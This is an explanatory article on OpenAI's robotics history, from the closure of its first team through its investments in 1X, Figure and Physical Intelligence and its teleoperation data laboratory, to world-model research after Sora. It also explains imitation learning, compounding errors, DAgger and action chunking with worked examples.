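Altman called the robotics work premature, while Zaremba defended its direction. Zaremba's version deserves more weight on the details because he led the team and spoke within eight months of the decision, although he was defending his own work. Altman made his two statements more than three years and nearly six years after the decision. In 2026 he also had to justify closing Sora, and a history of similar choices helped him do so.

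### Whether money could have bought the data

The case against the closure is that robot data was scarce because hardly anyone had paid to collect it. Zaremba came close to making this case when Biewald asked what he would do if he ran a robotics company. He said he would choose a task with simple movements and a big enough market, hire plenty of people to operate robots, and collect a million trajectories, or recordings of a robot doing a task. (The Gradient Dissent transcript says "parallel operation", which is almost certainly a mishearing of "teleoperation".) He would then use the recordings to train a model by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Imitation learning is a form of this. He thought researchers were too excited about reinforcement learning and almost shied away from the simpler method.

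This would not have been very expensive. If each recording lasted 30 seconds, a million of them would take about 8,300 hours. Even if resetting the objects and repairing the robots tripled the time, a dozen or so operators with a robot each could finish in about a year. OpenAI had just paid for months of computing to train a policy that handled only a cube, so it could surely have afforded the recordings.

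Some companies did take this route. Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, who had all done robot-learning research at OpenAI, left in 2017 to found Covariant with Tianhao Zhang. Covariant put picking robots into warehouses and trained its models on the data they recorded, an approach close to Zaremba's. Ambi Robotics did much the same with parcel sorting. By 2026, Generalist AI had half a million hours of data, about 60 times the total length of Zaremba's million recordings. These companies have shown that a determined buyer can obtain large amounts of robot data. However, Covariant and Ambi collected theirs from narrow kinds of work, and OpenAI had wanted a robot for general housework.

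McGrew's experience also suggests that data alone would not have been enough in 2020. Before joining OpenAI, he considered founding a robotics company and taught a robot to play checkers using a camera. According to Y Combinator's *How To Build The AGI Future*, the exercise convinced him that robotics was "definitely not the right startup" for 2015 or 2016.

By 2025 McGrew thought differently. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had spent years on a single problem, the Rubik's Cube, while the start-up Physical Intelligence could now solve a range of problems in months, including folding laundry and packing egg crates. He thought Physical Intelligence could do this only because it could build on existing frontier models. A language model lets people describe a new task to a robot easily, and a strong vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into a form it can use, gives the robot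 a head start in recognising what is in front of it.

If McGrew is right, a robot would have learned much less from a million recordings in 2020 than it could from the same recordings in 2025. OpenAI could probably have built a good picking robot by paying for data, as Covariant did, but it still could not have built a general household robot. Closing the team made sense for a company whose goal was AGI. Zaremba never claimed that robotics could not advance, which would be harder to defend.

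### Where the people and ideas went

OpenAI said only that it had moved the team to other projects. Zaremba told Biewald that he already managed other teams, which had made significant progress. By the time of a second interview, *OpenAI Codex, GPT-3, Robotics, and the Future of AI* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he was leading OpenAI's work on language and code generation. This included Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on billions of lines of public code.

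Some of the robotics team's ideas had moved into OpenAI's language models before its members moved to other work. McGrew told Y Combinator that OpenAI learned the value of scale by feeding huge amounts of experience into a neural network that played the video game Dota 2, then applied that lesson to the robot hand. In the hand project, the team also hoped that sufficiently varied training would produce abilities beyond the narrow task. After the first GPT model seemed to work, OpenAI applied both ideas to later GPT models.

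This is one participant's recollection, and the influence is hard to trace in detail. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, before the hand had solved a cube, so it can only have drawn on the earlier work with the block. Still, Zaremba also said that robotics had given OpenAI "plenty of insights for other projects", and he did not regret the years he had spent on it.

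## Supplying models to other companies' robots, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor in other companies and then as a supplier of models to one of them. On 23 March 2023, 1X (2023) announced that the OpenAI Startup Fund had led a $23.5 million funding round for the company. 1X was a Norwegian robot maker, until recently called Halodi Robotics. It already sold EVE, a wheeled robot, and planned to use the money to build more of them and to develop NEO, a humanoid with legs.

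1X described OpenAI as a partner, but the announcement gave no terms for any joint work on AI. The Decoder dates the partnership to 2022 and links it to 1X's first use of AI models in its robots. According to Contrary Research, however, 1X also hired the former Google researcher Eric Jang that year, as it began to combine its hardware with modern AI. There is therefore little evidence that OpenAI ever supplied a model for 1X's robots.

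The agreement with Figure, a Californian start-up, was more definite. On 29 February 2024, Figure (2024) announced a $675 million funding round, in which the OpenAI Startup Fund took part, and a separate agreement with OpenAI to develop AI models for humanoid robots. Figure was then 21 months old and had 80 employees.

OpenAI also invested in Physical Intelligence, which makes models for robots but does not sell robots. BNN Bloomberg reported that its founders included Karol Hausman, formerly of Google, and the professors Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn. OpenAI joined the company's first funding round, according to McKay's *Physical Intelligence Raises $70M to Build AI-Powered Robots for Any Application*. OpenAI invested again in November 2024, when investors valued the company at about $2.4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M to create a brain*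 (2024).

| Date | Company | Whole round | OpenAI's role | Agreement to supply models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1X | $23.5 million | Its fund led the round | "Partnering", without published terms |
| February 2024 | Figure | $675 million | Its fund was one of several investors | Yes |
| March 2024 | Physical Intelligence | $70 million | One of several investors | None known |
| November 2024 | Physical Intelligence | $400 million | One of several investors | None known |

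OpenAI contributed only a small part of the total, at least in Figure's case. Bloomberg reported shortly before the announcement that OpenAI was investing $5 million, less than 1% of the round.

### What each side of the Figure deal provided

Figure was to contribute its knowledge of robot hardware and software, and OpenAI its research on models. Microsoft, another investor, would provide cloud computing for training and storage. The stated aim was to help Figure's robots "process and reason from language". In a post reproduced in The Smarter Sunday's *Figure raises $675M at $2.6B valuation and collaborates with OpenAI*, OpenAI similarly said it would extend its multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, to "robotic perception, reasoning, and interaction". Neither description mentioned controlling the robots' joints.

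In *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, O'Brien (2024) reported that the companies kept the financial terms private. O'Brien expected OpenAI to build specialised models for Figure from existing technology such as GPT and Sora. Figure's announcement didn't mention who would own the data its robots recorded, although that data would become valuable to anyone training a robot policy.

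In March 2024, Figure released a video of its Figure 01 robot talking with a man across a table. The man asked for something to eat, and the robot handed over an apple, the only food there. It then explained its choice while putting rubbish into a basket. Corey Lynch, an AI engineer at Figure, described on X how the system worked:

1. Software turned the man's speech into text.
2. OpenAI's model received this text, pictures from the robot's cameras and the conversation so far. It composed a reply, which other software read aloud, and chose which of the robot's trained behaviours to run.
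3. Figure's policy for that behaviour took in camera images ten times a second. It put out targets for the wrists and fingers 200 times a second.
4. Figure's whole-body controller moved the joints towards those targets and kept the robot balanced.

OpenAI's model inferred that the man wanted the apple, and Figure's software had the robot pick it up. The model could combine behaviours Figure had already trained but couldn't add new ones, so a better language model would not have enabled the robot to peel an apple if nobody had trained it to.

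The video showed a few objects and included no success rate. Forbes, as quoted by OODA Loop, called the robot's speech and reasoning "rudimentary". Still, the robot could interpret a vague request, which the Rubik's Cube hand could not do.

Figure's next robot, Figure 02, also used OpenAI's models for speech and vision, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* reported that Figure was still testing robots with OpenAI's models at BMW in January 2025.

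### The research group of 2024

OpenAI was meanwhile rebuilding its own research group. Two sources told Forbes in May 2024 that OpenAI meant to "coexist" with robot makers and develop technology for them to build into their own systems. This is consistent with OpenAI's job advertisement for an engineer to train multimodal models that would "unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots" (quoted in Oitzman, 2024, *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*).

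The job also involved collecting robot data, evaluating models and exploring new model architectures. OpenAI evidently planned to do more than connect ChatGPT to a robot, because a model used only for conversation and choosing behaviours needs little robot data. The group could also draw on some experience, since several members of the first team still worked at the company.

OpenAI was in an awkward position from the start because it was supplying robot makers while hiring the same kind of engineers. According to SiliconANGLE, it had already competed "head to head" for staff with companies in the market it hoped to serve. Forbes's sources didn't know whether OpenAI would make hardware itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI has considered developing a humanoid robot* (2024) relays a report by The Information that some OpenAI employees had raised the idea of a humanoid by that December. OpenAI posted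 its first advertisements for hardware engineers in January.

### Why Figure left

Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the agreement on 4 February 2025, less than a year after it began. On X, he attributed the decision to a breakthrough in "fully end-to-end robot AI" that Figure had "built entirely in-house", according to ForkLog. In end-to-end robot AI, a single trained system turns camera images into movement. He promised to show the result within 30 days.

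Adcock also told TechCrunch that a company had to integrate its robots and their AI closely: "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware." Two days after the split, he said language models were becoming "smarter yet more commoditized", meaning that many suppliers offered similar ones. He said they had become the smallest part of Figure's problem, and that controlling a robot at high speed in the real world was much harder.

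Figure met its deadline by presenting Helix, a vision-language-action model with two parts, on 20 February. A network with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network used the result to set targets for the robot's upper body 200 times a second. By March 2025, both Figure 01 and Figure 02 ran on Helix, according to Contrary Research.

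Helix supports Adcock's point about commoditized models. Figure built the larger network from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and this could replace OpenAI's model in interpreting the scene. The claim "built entirely in-house" was an exaggeration because Figure still relied on another developer's pre-training. However, that developer could not withdraw the model or see Figure's data.

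Figure also had a commercial reason to leave. Six weeks before the split, the press had reported OpenAI's interest in a humanoid, and The Decoder suggested that the two companies might become competitors. A robot maker would not want to share its plans and recordings with a future rival. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on the timing, and Adcock gave only technical reasons in his statements that week.

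OpenAI doesn't appear to have given its own public account of the split. It answered Shao's questions about robotics in November 2026, but Shao reports only that Figure decided to develop its own AI.

Adcock's account may be self-serving, since a chief executive has reason to present a lost partner as unnecessary. In April 2025, Del Rey (2025) reported in Fortune that Figure's work at BMW was more modest than Adcock's comments and the company's videos had suggested.

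### Can an outside company supply a robot's model?

In 2025 the robot makers and the model suppliers had opposite answers to this question, and both could point to some evidence.

Adcock's answer was no, and fast control does favour a company that designs the robot and its model together. At 200 targets a second, a new target is due every 5 milliseconds, so ten would fall due during a 50-millisecond round trip to a data centre. Engineers therefore usually run the fast part on the robot, which means an outside supplier would have to hand over a copy of its model. OpenAI normally kept its best models on its own servers.

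A policy also depends on details of the robot's body, such as the friction in a finger or the position of a camera. OpenAI's first team had seen this when its old block policy did much worse on an updated robot hand. A supplier that doesn't control the hardware may face the same problem whenever a customer changes a part.

Physical Intelligence wanted one model to serve many kinds of robot, an approach Demaitre (2024) covered in *Physical Intelligence raises $400M for foundation models for robotics*. A manufacturer mostly records data from its own machines, while a supplier can combine recordings from many. If folding a towel with one robot arm teaches a model something useful about folding with a different arm, the supplier has an advantage that a single manufacturer can't easily match.

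Physical Intelligence had some results to support this. Its first model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings, covering seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, and could fold laundry and assemble boxes. In February 2025 the company released π0 for anyone to download and reported that 1 to 20 hours of new recordings had been enough to adapt it to a variety of tasks. Twenty hours is 0.2% of the original training data, a small amount for a robot maker to collect. However, the company ran these tests itself, on robot arms fixed to tables or wheeled bases, so it was still unclear whether the method would work for a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

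The two cases suggest that a supplier needs plenty of robot data but doesn't need to manufacture the robot. Physical Intelligence could offer a policy because it had collected recordings on robots that other companies made. OpenAI had supplied Figure with the part of the system that needed the least robot data and was the easiest to replace. The end of the Figure deal is good evidence against that arrangement but much weaker evidence against outside suppliers in general.

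### The talks about buying 1X

OpenAI also discussed buying the robot maker 1X but reached no agreement, according to 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026), published in August. Another article on the same Chinese news site, *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026), dates the talks to 2025. Both articles rely on anonymous sources and draw on reporting by The Information, so they don't independently confirm each other.

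The claim is still credible because Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that OpenAI once considered buying Figure, and by 2025 OpenAI was advertising for hardware engineers. Buying Figure would have given OpenAI a finished robot and the data from it, which it lacked as a supplier.

Price may have been an obstacle, although neither article gives a reason for the failure. Investors valued 1X at $820 million in January 2025. Later that year, the company sought up to $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to *Humanoid Robot Developer 1X Targets $1 Billion in New Funding* by Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau. It raised less than half that amount.

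### Where the companies stand in late 2026

1X and Figure both develop their own models. 1X's NEO runs on Redwood, according to 华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026), which found no sign of a shared technical system with OpenAI. In January 2026, 1X introduced a world model that predicts a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, then works out the movements from it. Early customers can book a 1X employee to supervise or steer NEO remotely through tasks it hasn't learned, and the recordings help train later models.

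1X took more than 10,000 orders for the $20,000 robot in its first week on sale in October 2025. By late August 2026, the company had delivered none to customers. The Japanese investor SoftBank, a major shareholder in OpenAI, was then negotiating to buy a majority stake in 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*.

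Figure has kept investing in the fast control and robot data that Adcock considered most important. The second version of Helix runs on a computer in the robot and controls its whole body, including more than 30 joints. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026) reported that the company planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026. Investors last valued Figure at $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation when the OpenAI deal began. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), Adcock now promises robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes and faces renewed scrutiny over such claims.

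The independent suppliers have also grown. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Sacra. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had discussed buying the company that spring, according to NeuronFeed, citing The Information. Skild AI, which sells one model for humanoids, four-legged robots and arms, went from no revenue to $30 million in 2025. By the end of January 2026, investors had valued it at $14 billion, more than 450 times that revenue.

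## The data-collection laboratory

In February 2025, the month Figure ended its agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI started a laboratory in San Francisco to record its own robot data. It expanded the laboratory quietly, and most of what outsiders know comes from Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, an investigation based on unnamed insiders and published in January 2026. By then the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size. About 100 data collectors worked in the same building as the company's finance team, teaching a robotic arm household tasks as part of an effort to build a humanoid. OpenAI declined to comment.

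The laboratory ran three shifts around the clock, and the collectors steered the arms with teleoperation controllers, according to Grandview Independent, a local news site. Gizmochina adds that at least a dozen robotics engineers worked there. Both sites repeat findings from Business Insider's investigation, so they don't confirm them independently.

OpenAI's own job listings are better confirmation. *Field Engineer* describes a "large, live operational environment" with many robot stations, where the engineer would deal with shift managers. In May 2025, OpenAI advertised for people to expand the data-collection programme, so the programme must have existed by then (*DAQ [data acquisition] Software Engineer*, 2025). *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* mentions a "large managed workforce" run through a services partner, so most of the collectors are probably contractors and would be left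 out of a count of OpenAI's robotics employees.

### The second site in Richmond

In December 2025, OpenAI told employees that it planned a second laboratory in Richmond, a port city across the bay from San Francisco. Its contracting agency advertised for a "robotics operator" there. A county record shows that OpenAI then signed a lease at 1411 Harbour Way South, recorded on 9 March 2026. According to Grandview Independent, the site has a warehouse of 202,371 square feet (about 18,800 square metres) and a small office area.

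Accounts of the building's purpose differ. SFist (2026) relayed a report in the San Francisco Business Times that OpenAI would probably manufacture robots there. Richmond's port director, Charles Gerard, told Richmondside that OpenAI would use the space for "operational software and hardware development and testing", and that it would not be a data centre. The mayor, Eduardo Martinez, said OpenAI had described an operation running day and night with 730 jobs, but he didn't know how many would be new. The Real Deal's *OpenAI’s Bay Area leasing streak nabs Richmond industrial deal* (2026) reports a broad range of permitted uses, including industry, logistics and warehousing.

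The round-the-clock operation and the earlier advertisement suggest data collection. However, a laboratory like the one in San Francisco would probably fill only a small part of the warehouse, so OpenAI may have planned to manufacture there too. In January the company had asked manufacturers in the United States for proposals covering robotics, among other things. OpenAI did not answer Richmondside's questions, and the mayor had seen no timetable for the move, so it is unclear whether any robots have started operating in Richmond.

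### How an operator controls the arm

In one common set-up, a person moves the joints of a "leader" arm by hand and a "follower" robot copies the movements. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) compares this with virtual-reality controllers. A leader arm lets the operator set every joint directly, while the controllers usually set only the position and angle of the robot's hand. A seven-jointed arm can hold its hand in the same place with the elbow high or low, so software has to set the elbow's position. The arm can also reach a pose, called a singularity, from which it can't move in the direction the operator wants, just as a fully stretched human arm can't reach further.

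Using a second robot as the leader is expensive. *GELLO* (2023) introduced a cheaper leader, a 3D-printed controller with the same joint arrangement as the robot and parts costing under $300. In a user study, people collected demonstrations more reliably and efficiently with it than with virtual-reality controllers or 3D mice. Controllers for thirty stations would cost less than $9,000 in parts, which is little compared with the cost of the robots and wages.

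### From recordings to a policy

OpenAI has not published its recording format, but public datasets give a good idea of what a laboratory like this produces. For *FineART* (2026), operators steered two robot arms while a computer logged the joints 300 times a second. Four cameras, one above the table, one low down and one on each wrist, took 30 images a second. Recordings averaged about two and a half minutes.

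People then have to check the recordings. *RoboDojo* (2026) inspected all 1,800 of its recordings to see whether the operator had finished the task and done it well. It also used four operators for each task, so that a policy would be less likely to pick up one person's habits. For *FineART*, a second team described the recordings in words and a third audited a sample.

OpenAI's *Operations Program Manager* lists data quality, throughput, downtime and operator productivity among the measures its laboratory tracks. These measures can conflict, because an operator who hurries may record more demonstrations but of lower quality.

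Imitation learning turns the recordings into a policy by reducing a measure of how far the policy's choices differ from the operators'. A simple version is

loss = (1/*N*) × Σ ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖²

where *o* is what the robot sensed at one recorded moment, *a* is the movement the operator made then, and π(*o*) is the movement the policy would choose. The double bars and the square mean adding up the squared differences over all the joints. The sum runs over all *N* recorded moments. Suppose the operator moved the elbow to 30° and the wrist to 10°, and the policy chooses 33° and 9°. That moment contributes 9 + 1 = 10. If training brings the choice to 31° and 10°, it contributes 1.

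This version has a weakness when operators solve a task in different ways. If half of them reach round a cup to the left and half to the right, the average of the two has the lowest loss, and it goes straight into the cup. Many recent policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them into a movement. During training, the program mixes a recorded movement with random noise *ε*,

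*z* = (1 − τ) × *ε* + τ × *a*

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. A network *v* then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, by reducing the average of

‖*v*(*z*, τ, *o*) − (*a* − *ε*)‖²

When the robot is working, the program starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. Some starting points lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, but few lead to the middle.

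### Testing on real robots

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what such training achieves. The group, which includes Covariant founders Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, trained policies on 7,000 hours of robot data, then ran 50 trials of each of three household tasks. The table gives results for their best diffusion policy, which refines noise as described above, and their best vision-language-action model, which adds a large pre-trained model.

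| Task | Diffusion policy: trials completed | Diffusion policy: average progress | Vision-language-action model: trials completed | Vision-language-action model: average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw bottles into a bin | 73.5% | 93.1% | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| Load plates into a rack | 23.2% | 74.1% | 30.0% | 75.7% |
| Turn mugs the right way up | 2.0% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 25.5% |

Thousands of hours of demonstrations were not enough for the model to handle mugs reliably, although the researchers later got better results with longer training and larger batches of data. The model's design also mattered. When the researchers connected its vision-language part to its movement part differently, it completed no trials on any of the three tasks after the same amount of training.

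They also looked for a way to test the policy without running a robot. The training objective, measured on recordings the policy had not seen, was unsuitable because in one case it got worse while the robot got better. The distance between predicted and recorded movements did track real performance, but it couldn't reliably predict success rates. For the same reason, Generalist AI's falling prediction errors may not mean that its robots succeed more often.

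### Why small errors compound

A policy can match the operators closely at every recorded moment and still fail, because its own movements determine what it senses next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that this violates a standard assumption of statistical learning, that a program will encounter the same kind of examples in use as in training. A slight error takes the robot into a situation the operators never recorded. The policy is less reliable there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

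Imagine a gripper reaching for the corner of a towel, with a policy that chooses ten movements a second. Each movement adds 0.1 mm of new error, and the existing error grows by 10% because the policy is on unfamiliar ground:

new error = 1.1 × old error + 0.1 mm

The error is 0.1 mm after one movement, 0.21 mm after two and 0.331 mm after three. The table compares this with a policy whose errors simply add up, and with one that has learned to remove 10% of the existing error each time. All the numbers are invented.

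| Time | Errors add up | Errors grow by 10% | Policy corrects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 mm | 1.6 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 2 seconds | 2 mm | 5.7 mm | 0.9 mm |
| 3 seconds | 3 mm | 16.4 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 5 seconds | 5 mm | 116 mm | 1.0 mm |

After three seconds the second policy would probably miss the corner, while the third would stay within a millimetre of its path for as long as it ran. But on the operators' path all three make the same 0.1 mm error, so no one could distinguish them from the recordings alone.

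*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where small disturbances would otherwise die out. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem appears milder when a program picks from a fixed set of actions than when it sets continuous quantities such as joint angles. These are worst-case results. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also reports that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent the growth, which is a good reason to record varied and even clumsy starts.

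Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy plans several movements at once. Allshire and colleagues' policies plan 30 movements at a time, or one second's worth. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that if a policy plans one movement at a time, its errors over *H* steps can grow in proportion to 2^*H*. If it plans *k* at a time, they can grow in proportion to (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 30 steps, the first figure is about a billion, although a real robot arm's errors could not grow that large. With chunks of ten, the second is 11³, or 1,331.

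The benefit of chunking seems to come from predicting the operator's movements from earlier observations. The same paper tested a delayed policy, which makes a decision at every step but bases it on what the robot sensed several steps earlier. This policy did about as well as chunking, so making fewer decisions is not necessary for the benefit, though people often explain it by saying that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up.

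### Collecting more data where the robot fails

To learn to recover, a policy needs examples that begin where it goes wrong. The 2010 paper introduced a method for this called DAgger:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it and see what situations it gets into.
3. Have an expert supply the right action for those situations.
4. Add these examples to the data, train again and repeat.

The paper proves that a policy trained this way can keep its total number of mistakes roughly proportional to the task's length. In the towel example, this would be like moving from the exponential column to one of the other two.

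In a robot laboratory, a person can watch the policy work and take over the controls to correct it when it starts to fail. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) tested both demonstrations and corrections on household tasks. Success rose steadily as the researchers added more of either, over the whole range they tried. Allshire and colleagues likewise say that complex skills need such corrections after the initial training.

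A laboratory with operators on every shift is well placed to have them correct the robots' policies. OpenAI's *Robotics Software Engineer* job listing describes a single programme for data collection and evaluation, so OpenAI evidently planned to test policies as well as record demonstrations. It has not said whether its data collectors also correct the policies.

### How much the laboratory might record

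OpenAI has not published the number of hours it has recorded. The reported staffing allows a rough calculation, with these assumptions:

- The 100 collectors are the total for all three shifts, and their number stays constant.
- Each works eight hours a day, 240 days a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.
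- Each operates a robot alone and records for half the shift. Breaks, repairs and putting objects back take up the rest.
- Checkers keep 80% of the recorded time.

The result is

100 × 240 × 8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 76,800 hours a year

This total is an illustration, not a report of OpenAI's output. The last two assumptions are guesses. If collectors recorded for 30% of the shift and checkers kept 70% of the recordings, the total would be about 40,000 hours. If collectors recorded for 70% and checkers kept 90%, it would be about 121,000 hours. The first year must also have produced less, because the laboratory was still growing. If the workforce rose steadily from 25 to 100, the main assumptions give 48,000 hours.

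Published datasets are much smaller. The figures for Galaxea and AgiBot below come from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which combined nine open datasets totaling just over 11,000 hours, including more than 3,600 hours from simulation.

| Dataset | Year | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboDojo*, real-robot training data | 2026 | 18 | 18 tasks |
| Galaxea Open-World | 2025 | about 500 | Household tasks, two-armed mobile robots |
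| PrimeBot | 2026 | 1,500 | Household tasks, partly recorded with hand-held grippers |
| *FineART* | 2026 | 1,718 | 151 tasks |
| AgiBot World Beta, gripper recordings | 2025 | 2,400 | About 200 types of task |
| ABC-130K, from Allshire and colleagues | 2026 | 3,553 | 195 tasks |
| OpenAI's laboratory, illustration for one year | – | 76,800 | Household tasks |

On these assumptions, the laboratory would record as much data as ABC-130K contains in less than three weeks. It would need about six weeks to match Zaremba's million short recordings, but six and a half years to reach the 500,000 hours that Generalist AI had by April 2026. OpenAI was probably collecting far more than any university group, but it was not necessarily ahead of its commercial competitors.

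Hours are a crude measure of the value of training data. A policy would learn less about housework from a thousand hours of handling one towel on one table than from a hundred hours in many kitchens. Allshire and colleagues also note that Open X-Embodiment, a public collection covering many robots and tasks, is hard to use because its quality varies and its labels are unreliable.

### Arms before legs

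In this laboratory, OpenAI evidently chose to work on everyday handling tasks before walking, though it may have worked on walking elsewhere. That order makes sense because an arm fixed in place can't fall over, and human demonstrations are most useful for handling objects, where Goldberg considers simulation least reliable. The arm recordings will help a humanoid only as far as a policy trained on them can adapt to different actuators, hands and camera positions.

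Paying people to demonstrate tasks was a clear change from the first team's reliance on simulation, and was close to what Zaremba had proposed for a robotics company.

It is not known what kind of model OpenAI trained on the recordings. It could have been a vision-language-action model, a world model, or a general-purpose model that also trained on other data. A world model is plausible for the early period, since OpenAI told Shao that its researchers began 2026 expecting to build on video models such as Sora.

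It is also unclear whether the laboratory is still recording after the reorganisation of November 2026. OpenAI was still advertising the field engineer's job on 30 October, two weeks before news of the reorganisation came out, so it probably still expected to need the robot stations then.

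## From video generation to OpenAI Robotics

The team that Altman named OpenAI Robotics grew out of research on generating video. In February 2024, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* introduced Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of video from a written description. Aditya Ramesh, who later led the robotics team, co-wrote the paper. He was also first author of the 2021 paper on DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.

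Sora was a diffusion model, so it made video by refining random noise step by step. OpenAI compressed each training video and cut it into small blocks, each covering part of the picture for a short time. The model received blocks with noise mixed in and learned to predict the clean ones. Nobody gave it rules about solid objects or three-dimensional space, yet people and scenery in its videos moved consistently as the camera shifted, and objects often reappeared after being hidden from view. OpenAI concluded that larger video models were a promising path to simulators of the physical world. It also acknowledged that in Sora's videos glass didn't shatter properly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

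OpenAI connected this research with robots when it released Sora 2 in September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* described "general-purpose world simulators and robotic agents" as the goal. Its main example was a basketball player missing a shot. Earlier models might move the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt, but in Sora 2's videos it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI argued that a useful simulator has to "model failure, not just success". Robots were only one possible use. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers also talked about digital copies of people doing tasks inside Sora.

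### Sora closes and its researchers stay

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company was short of computing power, which Sora used heavily, and wanted to concentrate on fewer products. Downloads of the app had fallen by 45% by January. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September as the date other companies' software loses access.

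A spokesperson told Axios that Sora's researchers would keep working on "world simulation research to advance robotics". Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Redirects Sora's Video Tech Toward World-Simulation for Robotics* reports, citing Computerworld, that their leader, Bill Peebles, described the new task as getting AI to understand the world by simulating "arbitrary environments at high fidelity". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported his departure on 17 April.

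### Altman's announcement

Altman said in his post of 31 May 2026 that Ramesh's world-simulation programme had evolved into the robotics team. The Decoder reported that the programme had also absorbed the Sora team after the closure. This can't be the team's whole history, because OpenAI had been hiring robot hardware engineers since January 2025 and recording robot arms since that February. The post probably describes how the research leadership developed, and those older efforts became part of the same team.

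Altman gave the team two aims. In the near term, its robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure. In the long term, OpenAI imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". The San Francisco laboratory had been teaching robotic arms household tasks, which suit the long-term aim much better than the near-term one. The Decoder found it unclear what OpenAI hoped to gain and suggested, without evidence, that the real purpose might be to get training data.

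OpenAI intended to develop the robots and their models together. Its job listings described a team that worked on "the entire model stack" and combined hardware with software to explore many forms of robot. OpenAI's first robotics team had to leave its robot hand's touch sensors unused. A team that both designs the hand and trains the policy can choose a sensor that the policy can learn from, or move a camera that the fingers keep blocking.

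### Pushing a mug with a world model

OpenAI has published almost nothing about how it planned to move from video generation to robot control. 宋 reports that the plan in early 2026 was to build physical intuition in a Sora-like model and distil it into robot policies, but gives no source for the distillation step. The papers below, all from other groups, illustrate the approach but do not document OpenAI's system.

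Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster 20 cm to the mug's right. One kind of world model takes the current camera image and a proposed arm movement, and predicts the video frames that would follow. *Hydra-0* (2026) points out that developers can train such a model on failed attempts as well as successful ones, because it only has to predict the result of the robot's movement.

The robot can then plan by testing movements in the model before it moves. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the planner first compares three very different pushes, then three similar to the best one.

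| Round | Length of push | Predicted movement of the mug | Distance from the coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| 1 | 20 cm | 17 cm | 3 cm |
| 1 | 30 cm | 26 cm | 6 cm |
| 2 | 18 cm | 15 cm | 5 cm |
| 2 | 23 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 28 cm | 24 cm | 4 cm |

The arm carries out the 23 cm push. Choosing a push this way is a small version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates, keeps the best and samples again near them. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) used the method to plan pushing, wiping and stacking on a real robot. In *World Action Planner* (2026), the planner chooses a position for the robot's hand, and an ordinary controller with no neural network moves a real arm there in 10 mm steps.

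A video model can also work from the instruction alone. Given "push the mug onto the coaster", it generates a clip of the arm doing so, and an inverse-dynamics model infers the movements that would produce the clip. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, express this as a product of two probabilities. Slightly simplified, it is

*p*(video, actions | past) = *p*(video | past) × *p*(actions | video, past)

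where "past" includes the instruction, the camera images so far and the positions of the robot's joints. The first factor on the right is ordinary video prediction, and the second is inverse dynamics. Say the gripper is 1 cm further right in one frame of the clip than in the frame before. The inverse-dynamics model puts out the joint movements that shift this particular gripper by 1 cm.

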